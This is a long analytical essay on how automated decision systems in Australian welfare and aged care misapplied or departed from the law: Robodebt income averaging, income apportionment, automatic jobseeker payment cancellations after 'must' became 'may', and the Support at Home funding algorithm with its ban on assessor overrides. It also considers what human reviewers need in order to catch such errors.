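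Correct code can also become wrong when the law changes and an agency doesn't update it. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under target compliance framework* reports that Australia unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments for this reason.

### A proxy for the legal test

Sometimes the data and the code are both accurate, but the system measures something other than what the law specifies. The best-known example is the Australian programme popularly called Robodebt, under which the benefits agency, Centrelink, raised debts against current and former claimants between July 2015 and November 2019.

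Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023), a statement by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, explains that when Centrelink suspected a debt, it asked the person for information to disprove it. If the person could not supply any, Centrelink divided the tax office's annual figure by the number of fortnights and assumed that the person had earned the same amount in each.

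Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped work and claimed a benefit for the other half. Her annual income was $13,000, which averages $500 over 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, the average implies she was overpaid $175 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. Centrelink would have billed her for $2,275, although she had earned nothing in those fortnights and owed nothing.

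Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage all year, but not for people who move in and out of work, as many benefit claimants do. No part of social security law permitted averaging, according to Anderson, and in many cases Centrelink had no real evidence that a debt existed.

A caseworker would have seen the same income, to the cent, in every fortnight of the year, which should look odd for a student with a casual job. Anyone who knew that the law required income to be assessed for each fortnight could have seen from one file that no payslip supported those figures. But identical entries were normal to staff who had been instructed to accept averages as evidence. A caseworker who obtained the student's payslips and cancelled her debt would have corrected only her case, and the same method would have kept producing debts for other people.

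### A misreading of the law

Centrelink made a different mistake, for much longer, in a practice called income apportionment, which used real payslips that each covered a week to a month. Until December 2020, section 1073B of the Social Security Act required Centrelink to spread a person's income evenly over the days of the benefit fortnight in which the person had earned or received it. Centrelink read this as allowing it to spread income over the whole period of a payslip, even when that period ran across two benefit fortnights. Anderson accepted that the agency had genuinely misunderstood the law.

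Anderson gives the example of a casual worker whose payslip shows $1,400 for 14 days, seven in one benefit fortnight and seven in the next. She earned $1,120 in the first fortnight and $280 in the second, but Centrelink would average the total to $100 a day and count $700 in each. That may make her first benefit payment too high and her second too low. These errors may not cancel out, because the first part of her income does not reduce the benefit and the benefit cannot fall below zero.

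The payslip in such a case is genuine, the total is right and the arithmetic follows the instructions. Comparing the file with others would only have reassured a caseworker, since they all contained the same error. To find it, somebody had to compare the instructions with the Act. Software repeats a misreading in every case, but so does a workforce trained on it. A second official checking this worker's file would have approved the same wrong figure. The practice dates from at least 2003, and probably from the early 1990s. The agencies learned of the problem only when a senator asked about it in October 2020.

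Even then, the right answer was unclear. If a payslip does not show which days a person worked, an official may have no way of finding out years later. Matthew Chaplin had a casual job in a grocery store while receiving youth allowance in 2014 and 2015. His weekly payslips gave his total hours but not the days he worked. He had also reported his pay after tax instead of before tax, and Centrelink billed him for $911.98, which a tribunal later reduced to $806.16. He argued that income should not count at all if nobody could tell when he earned it. In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026), the High Court of Australia unanimously rejected this argument and held that an official who cannot tell when someone earned money must count it in the fortnight when the person received it.

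That ruling came more than five years after the agencies learned of the error. A correction should restore the result the rule required, but during those years the government's own lawyers disagreed about what that was. Centrelink paused most of the affected reviews from 2021. Anderson thought a pause was reasonable, because recalculating debts on a doubtful reading of the rule might only have created more decisions to undo.

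### From one file to every like case

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that an Australian tribunal hearing a full appeal must reach the "correct or preferable" decision, meaning the correct one where the law allows only one and the preferable one where it allows several. An agency could sort the rulings it loses in the same way. If the tribunal found that the agency had misread the Act, the agency should look for everyone else in the same position, but there may be no one else affected if the tribunal merely preferred a warning to a penalty.

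During Robodebt, the agencies did no such sorting. Tribunals ruled against averaging in individual cases, but the agencies had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or bringing important ones to senior officials. A Federal Court judge later said the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding those rulings, or by appealing so that a court could settle the question. Hundreds of thousands of people suffered in the meantime. Similarly, in Michigan, the judges hearing appeals had seen enough bad MiDAS cases by 2014 that they alerted the agency, and one called its evidence "laughable", but the automated findings continued until 2015.

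Australia eventually corrected Robodebt as a whole. In May 2020 the government announced it would refund repayments on debts based wholly or partly on averaged tax data, and the agency later said it would reduce those still outstanding to zero. Because the method had no legal basis, the agency did not have to work out each person's true fortnightly income before returning the money.

With income apportionment, the agencies at first planned to recalculate a debt only if the person asked for a review. Anderson (2023), in *Accountability in Action*, called this unfair and unreasonable. The plan left out people who did not know about the error, had already lost their appeals, or had been underpaid by Centrelink. Underpaid people were especially unlikely to complain, because a claimant who gets $40 too little one fortnight may never suspect an error, unlike someone who has a demand for money to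 question.

The law allowed officials to reopen an old decision without a request if there was "sufficient reason". But the staff instructions said nobody expected them to start such reviews. Anderson objected that this discouraged officials from using a discretion the law had given them, which comes close to fettering. The agencies denied it but agreed to reword the instructions. So although a misapplied rule has one right result, officials may have discretion over whether to look for other people it harmed.

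Asking for a review did not help much either. By August 2023, about 15,000 review requests were on hold, along with nearly 7,000 requests for an explanation and about 87,000 possible debts that nobody had assessed. The reviews had been waiting for an average of 427 days, against a target of 49.

Because the agencies relied on complaints, they also badly underestimated the problem. They first estimated that about 100,000 debts were affected. Anderson recommended that they examine a sample of old files. In *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.2) Bill 2025*, Anderson (2025) told a parliamentary inquiry that after they did so, the estimate rose to 5.5 million potentially affected debts held by 3 million people. The Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee reports that 63 per cent of the sampled debts had relied on apportionment. If the same share applies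 to all 5.5 million, about 3.5 million debts were wrongly calculated.

Correcting all the debts would have been very hard. Only a manual check can show whether apportionment affected a particular debt, and the debts were 19 years old on average. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025), recalculating them would have taken thousands of officials many years. Recalculation would not always have helped the people concerned, because in 35 to 40 per cent of sampled cases the lawful method would have produced a slightly higher debt.

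Anderson had suggested that the government consider waiving the debts. The government replied that a general waiver would be unfair to people who had to repay other debts. Anderson answered that it may be fair to treat people differently when the agency has broken the law in calculating what they owe. His argument is stronger, but a waiver would not have helped people who were underpaid or people who had already repaid, who held about 97 per cent of the debts.

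In late 2025 parliament passed an Act validating past decisions that would have been invalid only because the agency used apportionment (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). In law, there is therefore no longer a misapplied rule to correct. When Centrelink makes new decisions about those years, it must use the actual dates of earnings if it has them, apportionment if it doesn't, and the date of receipt only as a last resort.

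People with affected debts can apply for compensation until January 2027. Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* bases the amount on the size of the debt: the full amount for debts under $200, $200 for those up to $1,999, and at most $600 for the largest. The median affected debt is $330, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*. Someone with that debt would get $200 whether the agency's error had cost them $5 or $300. Someone who was underpaid and never had a debt gets nothing. The scheme is cheap to run, but it again depends on people applying.

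It also does not directly deal with criminal convictions. A court may have convicted someone of taking an amount that the agency had miscalculated, and a $600 payment does not correct that conviction. In November 2023, prosecutors told the benefits agency that two people convicted in cases involving apportionment were still in custody.

### What a reviewer needs

A person reviewing an automated decision needs the facts that went into it, the rule as the programmers coded it, the rule as the legislature enacted it, enough time, and the authority to change the result. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on human oversight of AI in American public benefits, makes proposals on most of these. De Liban had represented Arkansas home-care patients as a legal aid lawyer. The report defines AI broadly enough to include fixed-rule programs. It concedes that little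 research exists on what good oversight looks like in practice, so its proposals rest largely on experience. The cases above are a reasonable test of them.

The report recommends that staff see the raw information a claimant supplied as well as the system's interpretation of it. In Michigan, this would have alerted staff to the missing paper documents. It would have helped less with Robodebt, where the raw figure from the tax office could be accurate without showing a person's income in any particular fortnight. A reviewer also needs the power to obtain evidence that the system never collected, and a rule for cases like Mr Chaplin's, where the evidence no longer exists.

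Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff to know which factors produced a result, how the system weighed them, and what bugs and common failures it has. A nurse in Arkansas who knew about the cerebral palsy fault could have challenged the hours of every patient with that diagnosis. Agencies sometimes refuse to release such details because they say the information is a vendor's intellectual property. A reviewer could still learn a lot without seeing any code if the agency let her change one answer and run the calculation again.

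The report is less useful against a misreading of the law. It warns about errors in translating rules into code, but it does not specifically recommend that agencies have someone compare the code with the statute. A reviewer of an apportionment case could have had every payslip, a full account of the calculation and enough time, and still have found that everything matched. She would have missed the error because she lacked a copy of section 1073B and a reason to doubt the manual's account of it.

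Tribunal rulings can supply that reason, though tribunals are not always right. In August 2024 a tribunal cast doubt on the social services department's method of recalculating apportioned debts, and two months later the department said it would keep to its own reading. The Full Federal Court accepted the department's method in 2025, and the High Court dismissed Mr Chaplin's appeal the following year. An agency that thinks a tribunal has misread the law should get a court to decide, as the judge in the Robodebt case said.

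The time available for review depends partly on staffing. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that the number of reviewers should grow with the number of automated decisions, and that an agency should be extremely cautious about adopting a system it cannot oversee for long. Michigan dismissed its investigators as the accusations multiplied, and left more than 90 per cent of calls to its help line unanswered. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also suggest that agencies consider presuming decisions in the claimant's favour when a lack of oversight causes delays. That would have protected most of the people MiDAS accused. It would be riskier against organised criminals using stolen identities, who took much of the $100 billion to $135 billion that fraud cost American unemployment insurance during the pandemic. An agency would therefore need to keep some identity checks while presuming that claimants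 are eligible.

The report asks agencies to write down whether staff may replace a result entirely or only adjust it by a certain margin. But caseworkers usually have authority only over individual cases. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that when a system regularly underestimates the care needed by people with cerebral palsy, senior staff should repair the system instead of leaving frontline staff to raise the hours one patient at a time. Otherwise a patient's care depends on which nurse visits. Nurses still have to be able to correct individual cases, since the repair may take months, and somebody has to collect their corrections and notice that they concern the same diagnosis.

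The report also recommends dashboards that alert senior staff to unusual patterns, such as a sudden jump in notices about one issue. These would probably have exposed the problems with MiDAS, under which suspected fraud rose fivefold in a year and annual penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. They would not have caught the income apportionment error, because the agency had been making it for at least 17 years and there was no reason to expect a sudden change in the figures. To find a fault that old, an agency has to select files at random and recalculate them from the original documents, checking each step against the Act.

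## How software removed a discretion the law had granted

Recalculating old files exposes an error only where the law requires a particular result. In April 2022 Australia's parliament let officials choose whether to cancel a jobseeker's payment. For more than two years, the software went on cancelling payments as if they had no choice, even though an official had worked on every one of those cases.

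The cancellations happened under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018 and sets penalties for people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments, apply for too few jobs or neglect other duties. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, reduces or cancels them. Most jobseekers also deal with a contracted company, called a provider, which sets their tasks and can record a demerit when they miss one without a valid reason.

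After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. Anyone it finds capable enters the "Penalty Zone", where the first failure costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks' and the third ends the payment. The person must then reapply and go four weeks without payment. Cancellation therefore usually follows the eighth failure, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*. In 2025 most recipients got between $715 and $837 a fortnight, while one estimate put the poverty line for a single adult at $978.

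### From "must" to "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 gives the power to impose these penalties to the Secretary, who heads DEWR. Officials at Services Australia use that power on the Secretary's behalf. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) compares the section's old and new wording with what the agencies did.

| | Before 8 April 2022 | From 8 April 2022 |
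|---|---|---|
| First condition | Persistent failures | Unchanged |
| Second condition | No reasonable excuse for the latest failure | Unchanged |
| Legal consequence | The Secretary "must" reduce or cancel the payment | The Secretary "may" reduce or cancel it |
| What the software did at the third penalty | Cancelled the payment | Cancelled the payment |

Under both versions, officials had to judge whether an excuse was reasonable. The amendment added discretion in the strict sense by letting them choose not to penalise someone who had no reasonable excuse. The government's explanatory memorandum said this would help where a penalty was "not the appropriate response". Its example was someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. That person may have no excuse for missing the appointment, but an official could reasonably think four weeks without income far too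 harsh.

The workflow stayed the same. When someone in the Penalty Zone failed for the third time, a Services Australia official considered whether there was a reasonable excuse. If the official accepted one, the payment continued. If not, the official recorded the failure and the system immediately cancelled the payment, with no step for deciding whether cancellation was appropriate. The Ombudsman found that the officials did not consider that question themselves either, so the software was not overriding officials who wanted to be lenient.

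DEWR could truthfully have said that a human was involved in each case, because an official weighed the excuse and entered the finding that triggered the cancellation. But the law now required two decisions, and the official had made only one of them.

The system would also have passed a check for coding errors if the testers used the old rule. They would have entered persistent failures and no excuse, expected a cancellation, and got one. DEWR did find ordinary bugs in the same system. Two of them kept 1,165 jobseekers in the Penalty Zone too long, and the repair caused a third, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people. Testers can find errors like these by comparing the date a person should have left the Penalty Zone with the date in the system. A similar comparison would not reveal that nobody had exercised the discretion, because a person who did exercise it might also have decided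 to cancel the payment.

Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the system cancelled the payments of 964 people under this provision, some of them twice. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives the number as 9,642, apparently because the Ombudsman's report prints the footnote number 2 straight after 964. Another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically after the Secretary had ordered a pause, under a separate provision, section 42AM. It applies to people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks of being told to.

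The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report on the same events, counts 985 cancellations in the main group. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, but only about 16 per cent of the people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. In many of these cases, an official who could choose whether to cancel would have had a lot to consider.

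### Why the agencies missed it

The officials behind the amendment did not expect it to change anything in practice. DEWR told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the aim was to make the law better reflect existing procedures. Its policy team assumed that its lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the new wording. The department later said that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions", although the software was already making those decisions when the law was amended.

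Services Australia came close to finding the problem. In April 2021 DEWR sent it a draft of the bill. DEWR explained that "may" would replace "must" for flexibility and that it did not want to change how processes worked. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later. DEWR then repeated in an email that the bill would support existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

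The bill reached parliament a month after that meeting. The Ombudsman partly blames haste, because this was a small part of a large bill. But the Act did not take effect until April 2022, which left the agencies almost a year to reconsider the question.

Quality checks did not catch the problem either. DEWR tested its software against business rules, its own account of what a program should do, and the Ombudsman saw no evidence that these tests compared the software with the Act. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in legislation, but it also believed that automatic cancellation was lawful. The same thing had happened with income apportionment.

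Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR about something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. It did not announce the pause publicly at the time, and did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as the lawyers raised the risk, but thought it certainly should have stopped once it had the draft advice. That seems right, because a pause would only have delayed some penalties, while every further cancellation took four weeks' income from someone.

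The 2022 Act also required the Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a legal instrument covering fairness, transparency, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. DEWR drafted one, then put it aside to wait for government-wide rules after the royal commission into Robodebt, and the instrument still had not been made by August 2025. The Ombudsman thought the required safeguards could have reduced the risk of the error. That would have depended on what the safeguards contained, since DEWR said its draft put existing protections into law, and those protections had not caught the problem.

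DEWR also hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the whole system. Deloitte reported in June 2025 that the software had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the policy or the intent of the legislation. Deloitte could give no assurance about the decisions the system produced.

DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report, and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it. DEWR conceded that it had not sufficiently translated the law into decision-making and software in either 2018 or 2022. The two agencies have since agreed on a protocol for who must consult whom when the law changes.

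### Failing to choose and choosing in advance

Public law has two doctrines for unused discretion. An official fails to exercise a discretion when the law gives them a choice and they never make it, perhaps because they think the result is automatic. An official fetters a discretion when they know about the choice but will not depart from a fixed policy. Either error can make a decision unlawful, even if a proper decision would have had the same result.

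The classic English case on fettering is the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). The Board of Trade had a discretion to give firms grants towards their equipment, and its policy was to give nothing for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent £4 million on gas cylinders at £20 each. It challenged the refusal of a grant and lost. Lord Reid accepted that an authority handling many similar applications may develop "a policy so precise that it could well be called a rule", provided it will listen to "anyone with something new to say". The authority need not hold an oral hearing, and the officials here had carefully considered the company's arguments.

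On that reasoning, DEWR could probably have adopted a policy of normally cancelling payments at the third penalty, as long as officials would listen to reasons to decide otherwise. But the officials listened only to excuses, so nobody considered whether to spare a jobseeker who admitted having none but would lose her home without the payment.

The case is better described as a failure to exercise a discretion than as fettering, because nobody had adopted a policy on a choice they did not know existed. To correct fettering, an agency must allow departures from its rigid policy, but DEWR first had to make sure its officials knew they had a choice.

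Section 6A of the same Act allows the Secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the Secretary's own, so the use of a computer was not in itself the legal problem. The section makes the Secretary responsible for a cancellation, but it does not mean that anyone has considered whether to cancel.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 guide on automated decisions says that Australian courts have not clearly settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises agencies to get independent external legal advice before automating one. It is more favourable to software that supports an official, for example by listing the factors to consider and requiring a record of the reasons. It also says that testing should start from the legislation, continue throughout the system's life, and take place whenever an agency modifies the system.

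This is good advice for an agency that plans to automate a discretion, but DEWR had automated a duty that parliament later made discretionary. The agencies did not modify the system in response, so a policy of retesting after each modification would not have prompted a test. Agencies also need to retest when the law changes.

The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) deals with an earlier stage. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, wrote it for the officials who tell OPC what a bill should do. It says they should consider how computer systems will be used in any administrative decisions the bill involves, and warns that Senate committees will check whether automation might fetter a discretion by applying fixed criteria inflexibly. A one-word change in a long bill could still escape attention, but if DEWR had followed this advice in 2021, it would have had to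 answer the question Services Australia was asking.

### Remaking decisions that nobody made

To work out compensation, DEWR had to imagine decisions that officials should have made up to three years earlier. Limits on back payments left no practical remedy under social security law, so DEWR used a general government scheme for people harmed by defective administration. DEWR's *Standard Operating Procedures* told reviewers to accept that the administration had been defective, and then decide whether an official using the discretion properly would probably have let the payment continue. If so, the person got at least the four weeks' money; otherwise, the person could send more information.

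That test is hard to apply to a discretionary decision. Under the procedures, different people may reasonably reach different conclusions from the same information, so a reviewer has to guess what an imaginary colleague would have chosen.

The factors in the procedures also fit the amendment poorly. The main ones, such as homelessness, illness and a death in the family, come from the legal list of reasonable excuses, which officials were already supposed to consider. Most of the others concern whether the person was able to comply. Reviewers could consider how cancellation would affect the person, but the lists give little guidance on someone who could have complied, didn't, and would suffer badly from the penalty. Some questions concern plain errors instead, such as whether a provider had sent someone over 60 to Work for the Dole, a programme that should not have been compulsory at that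 age.

By 1 December 2025, DEWR had made 651 recommendations for compensation, which suggests that about two-thirds of those affected would probably have kept their payments. This is only a rough measure of the effect of the missing discretion, because reviewers could use information that emerged later, and some of these people may have had a reasonable excuse. But it is strong evidence that officials would not have cancelled nearly all the payments anyway. Services Australia had by then helped repay 604 people a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each.

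The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this approach unfair and unreasonable. Because of the agencies' mistake, people had to find evidence from years earlier and make a separate claim for further losses, such as the cost of borrowing money. DEWR did not tell them in its first letter when the cancellation had happened. It defended the approach by saying that the scheme requires it to assess the actual harm to each person.

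That defence is weaker here because reviewers often could only guess what should have happened, whereas they could have established it if they had been correcting a wrong date. At the average amount already paid, compensating the other 300 or so people would have cost roughly $450,000. Paying everyone the four weeks' money and considering further losses separately would have been fairer, and probably not much more expensive after counting the cost of the individual reviews.

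The Ombudsman's second report also found that officials at Services Australia often had only minimal, generic notes from providers about a jobseeker's circumstances, a problem that a new step in the software will not fix. In the cases the Ombudsman's staff examined, the result depended most on how well people could explain their personal difficulties to an official they had never dealt with. Between July and September 2024, 61 per cent of findings that someone was not capable of meeting the requirements resulted from newly disclosed information.

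Cancellations under section 42AF(2) have not resumed. In an August 2026 statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's Secretary, Duggan, expected them to restart in the first quarter of 2027, with human involvement in key parts of the process. According to DEWR, cancellations under section 42AM and suspensions for refusing work restarted on 26 October 2026. That month DEWR also planned to begin inviting people to claim compensation for incorrect cancellations, using its own records to find those most likely to qualify. The Digital Protections Framework was still a draft, more than four years after parliament required it.

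The government has promised $44 million to repair the framework, and The Point (2026) reports that most of it will go towards "human decision-makers". Since an official took part in all 985 cancellations, hiring more officials will not be enough. They will also need to know that they can leave a payment in place, have enough information to decide whether they should, and be able to stop the system from cancelling it when they record a failure.

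## When assessors may change the answers but not the result

The jobseekers' software left out a choice that the law had given to officials. Australia's home care software, by contrast, gives assessors a button that can change an older person's funding level, although the law forbids them to use it that way.

Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services such as cleaning, meal preparation and gardening so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. An assessor interviews each applicant and fills in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm uses the answers to assign the applicant one of eight funding levels, and another sets the applicant's priority in the queue. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the levels run from $10,731 to $78,106 a year, and an error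 of one level can change an applicant's funding by $5,300 to $20,000 a year.

### From the interview to the funding level

Much of the questionnaire is about what the person can do. One question in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* is about getting to places beyond walking distance, and the possible answers are "without help", "with some help" and "completely unable". Some answers bring up further questions. If a person has urinary incontinence, for example, the assessor may complete a standard scale to measure it, and the software adds up the score. The questionnaire contains 11 of these clinically validated tests.

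Officials told a Senate hearing in early 2026 that an assessment could take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, and that assessors did about 24 per cent of assessments by telephone. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that assessors can also type comments, but the algorithm does not use them. The comments help the assessor write a support plan after the algorithm has set the funding.

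The algorithm has three layers, according to internal documents released as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026). The first covers the person's abilities, and the second covers how well their needs are already being met. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and help. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets out the first two layers. The Rules do not contain the third layer's regression equations, which are formulas fitted to past cases.

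The tool therefore combines fixed legal criteria with a statistical score. An applicant who expected level 5 but gets level 3 can check only part of the calculation against the Rules, so she may be unable to tell whether the software misapplied a rule or correctly applied one that suits her badly. In October 2025 an official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Both could be right, since a simple formula can still be unavailable to the people it affects. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson thought it was unclear whether outside experts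 could use that information to reproduce a result.

An official called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the point of delegates was if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, replied that they check that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. In her account, the human decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. This check matters because one wrong answer could cost an applicant thousands of dollars a year, but it leaves nobody to decide whether the funding is enough.

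### What an assessor may change

The department announced the present limits in a new edition of its assessment manual the day before the programme began. It said the limits followed legal advice on section 81-10. With a change made in June 2026, they now work as follows.

| Change the assessor wants to make | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Correct an answer before finalising the questionnaire | Yes |
| Correct an answer after finalising it | Yes, since 29 June 2026, if the delegate returns the assessment |
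| Recommend restorative, end-of-life or transition care, which are short-term programmes | Yes, within each programme's rules |
| Recommend residential care | Yes |
| Move a person from one ongoing funding level to another | No |
| Give ongoing home support to someone the algorithm found ineligible | No |

People who transferred from the previous programme keep the level they had if the algorithm gives them a lower one on reassessment. The department made no exemption for First Nations people, though it told assessors to consider using culturally appropriate tests.

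The software will still accept a change from one ongoing level to another. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing warns assessors that they "must not" make such a change and tells delegates not to approve it. Anyone who uses the override button must enter a reason, and the department monitors overrides as part of managing its contracts with the assessment organisations. On the department's reading, the Rules give assessors no discretion to make this change, so an assessor who follows the department's instruction is not fettering a discretion.

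Suppose Mrs Novak, who is 84, says she gets to the shops without help, and the algorithm puts her at level 3. Her daughter then explains that she drives her mother there every week and walks round with her. The assessor changes the answer to "with some help" and runs the algorithm again. Changing the answer is a correction whether or not the level goes up.

Now suppose every answer was accurate the first time. The assessor has watched Mrs Novak on her stairs and thinks she will soon have a bad fall unless she gets level 5. The assessor can write this in a comment box, but the comment doesn't affect the funding, and the assessor cannot change the level from 3 to 5. If the software has applied the Rules properly, raising the level would be an exception, which the assessor has no power to make.

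Until 29 June 2026, finalising the questionnaire locked the answers, although a delegate could request a correction within 42 days of the decision. Now a delegate can return the assessment before deciding, and the assessor can amend it. The delegate then sees both the original and new results, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Professor Kathy Eagar, one of the tool's best-known critics, called this a "workaround" that saved the department from admitting a problem. She is right that it doesn't help people whose answers were accurate. But people do give wrong answers, and it is odd that the programme ran for almost eight months without a simple way to correct those answers before a decision.

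### Adjusting the answers to reach a level

An assessor who thinks level 3 is unsafe for Mrs Novak can raise it only by changing answers on the questionnaire, and some answers leave room for this. Suppose Mrs Novak can reach the shops only if her daughter lifts her in and out of the car. One sensible assessor might choose "with some help" and another "completely unable". The department expects assessors to use clinical judgment in answering, so choosing between the two is part of the job. But an assessor who has already seen a low result may go back and settle every borderline answer in Mrs Novak's favour, without writing anything they know to be false. Some assessors might also enter answers they know to be false.

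Nobody appears to have published evidence that assessors do this. The department could look for it by comparing the original and revised results of reopened assessments. If the revisions nearly always raised the level, and often by just enough to cross a threshold, that would be a warning sign but not proof of dishonesty. Families and assessors are more likely to recheck a result that looks too low than one that looks generous, so even honest corrections would mostly push funding up. A better test would be to send a second assessor, who has not seen either result, to interview a sample of the same people.

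Adjusted answers would cause trouble even when they produced the right level of funding. Mrs Novak's record would describe someone more disabled than she is, and the people planning her care might rely on it. The department would also lose information about the algorithm. If assessors could openly change a 3 to a 5, analysts could count these disagreements and look for patterns. An assessor who changes three answers instead leaves a file in which the algorithm seems to have been right. The department used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm. If it does so again, adjusted answers will affect the next version.

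### Equal treatment and a limited budget

The department defends the bar mainly as a way to treat people equally. Greg Pugh, the official responsible for home support, told the Senate hearing that assessors had a lot of discretion under the old Home Care Packages programme. People with similar clinical needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of packages at level four, the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60 per cent. Pugh also said that some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to the programme's $4 billion in accumulated unspent funds.

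The difference between jurisdictions is worryingly large, and health is unlikely to explain all of it. But the department would have to compare people with similar needs to find out how much was due to assessors. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may be unable to find a provider or may be saving their funding in case they get worse. When an MP complained in late 2026 that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

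The budget argument is better. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026. If assessors raise many people's levels and the government does not add money, other people may have to wait longer. An assessor has a strong reason to be generous because she meets the person she is assessing at home but does not meet the people waiting.

But barring overrides does not make assessors consistent. Two assessors can still give different answers about how much help Mrs Novak needs to reach the shops, particularly if one has only spoken to her by phone. The algorithm may then put her at a different level depending on which assessor she got. It treats people with the same answers alike, which is equal treatment only if the answers include everything that matters about their needs.

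### Results that clinicians think are wrong

Critics say they do not. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, along with long waits and co-payments, among the settings that too often speed up older people's decline. MND Australia, the charity for people with motor neurone disease, argued in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that investigators should examine the algorithm itself as well as the complaints about it. The tool could plausibly serve people with such a disease badly, because a questionnaire about what someone can do today may be a poor guide to what they will need in three months. SocialMag describes a complaint to the Ombudsman from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and serious needs, and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. That is a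 single case, and it concerns her place in the queue rather than her funding level.

Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" when it was turned into a prescriptive algorithm. The history of the trial data supports her objection. The department tells assessors that the algorithm is built on more than 22,000 assessments from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consulting firm Taylor Fry, which the department hired to review those data, mainly considered whether they were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It advised that such a system should run for a while without affecting anyone's funding. It did not review the modelling, and said that whether the system could replace a human decision-maker was outside its scope. The assessments are therefore a reasonable basis for a recommendation, but Taylor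 Fry's review does not support making the result binding.

Taylor Fry also found that assessors did very few memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important. Hindustan Times warns that the algorithm may underestimate cognitive needs, among others. The shortage of tests does not show that the algorithm undervalues dementia, but having so little data on cognition would make such a fault harder to detect.

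More fundamentally, there is no public evidence that anyone has compared the assessments with the care people turned out to need. The designers relied on experts' estimates of how much support a person with given answers would require. An assessor's opinion that Mrs Novak needs level 5 is the same sort of evidence. The assessor has met her, while the algorithm draws on the views of more than one expert, but neither advantage justifies ignoring the other source completely. The department's figures are a good reason to require written grounds for an override and to watch for assessors who make too many, but a weaker reason to forbid overrides, especially since the department already collects reasons and monitors the overrides it allows.

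### What the review figures measure

An applicant who disagrees with a decision has 28 days to ask the department for a review. By early April 2026 the department had registered about 800 requests. Reviewers had finished 181 of them and changed the decision in 24, or 13 per cent. Aged Care Guide published later figures while a bill to restore overrides was before the Senate. Reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

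In these later figures, reviewers changed the decision in 24 per cent of the 541 requests, but in 59 per cent of the 224 where they either affirmed or changed it. Both percentages are accurate, so the department could quote the lower one and its critics the higher one. It is unclear whether the 181 earlier cases included withdrawn requests, so the apparent rise from 13 per cent may be partly due to a change in what was counted.

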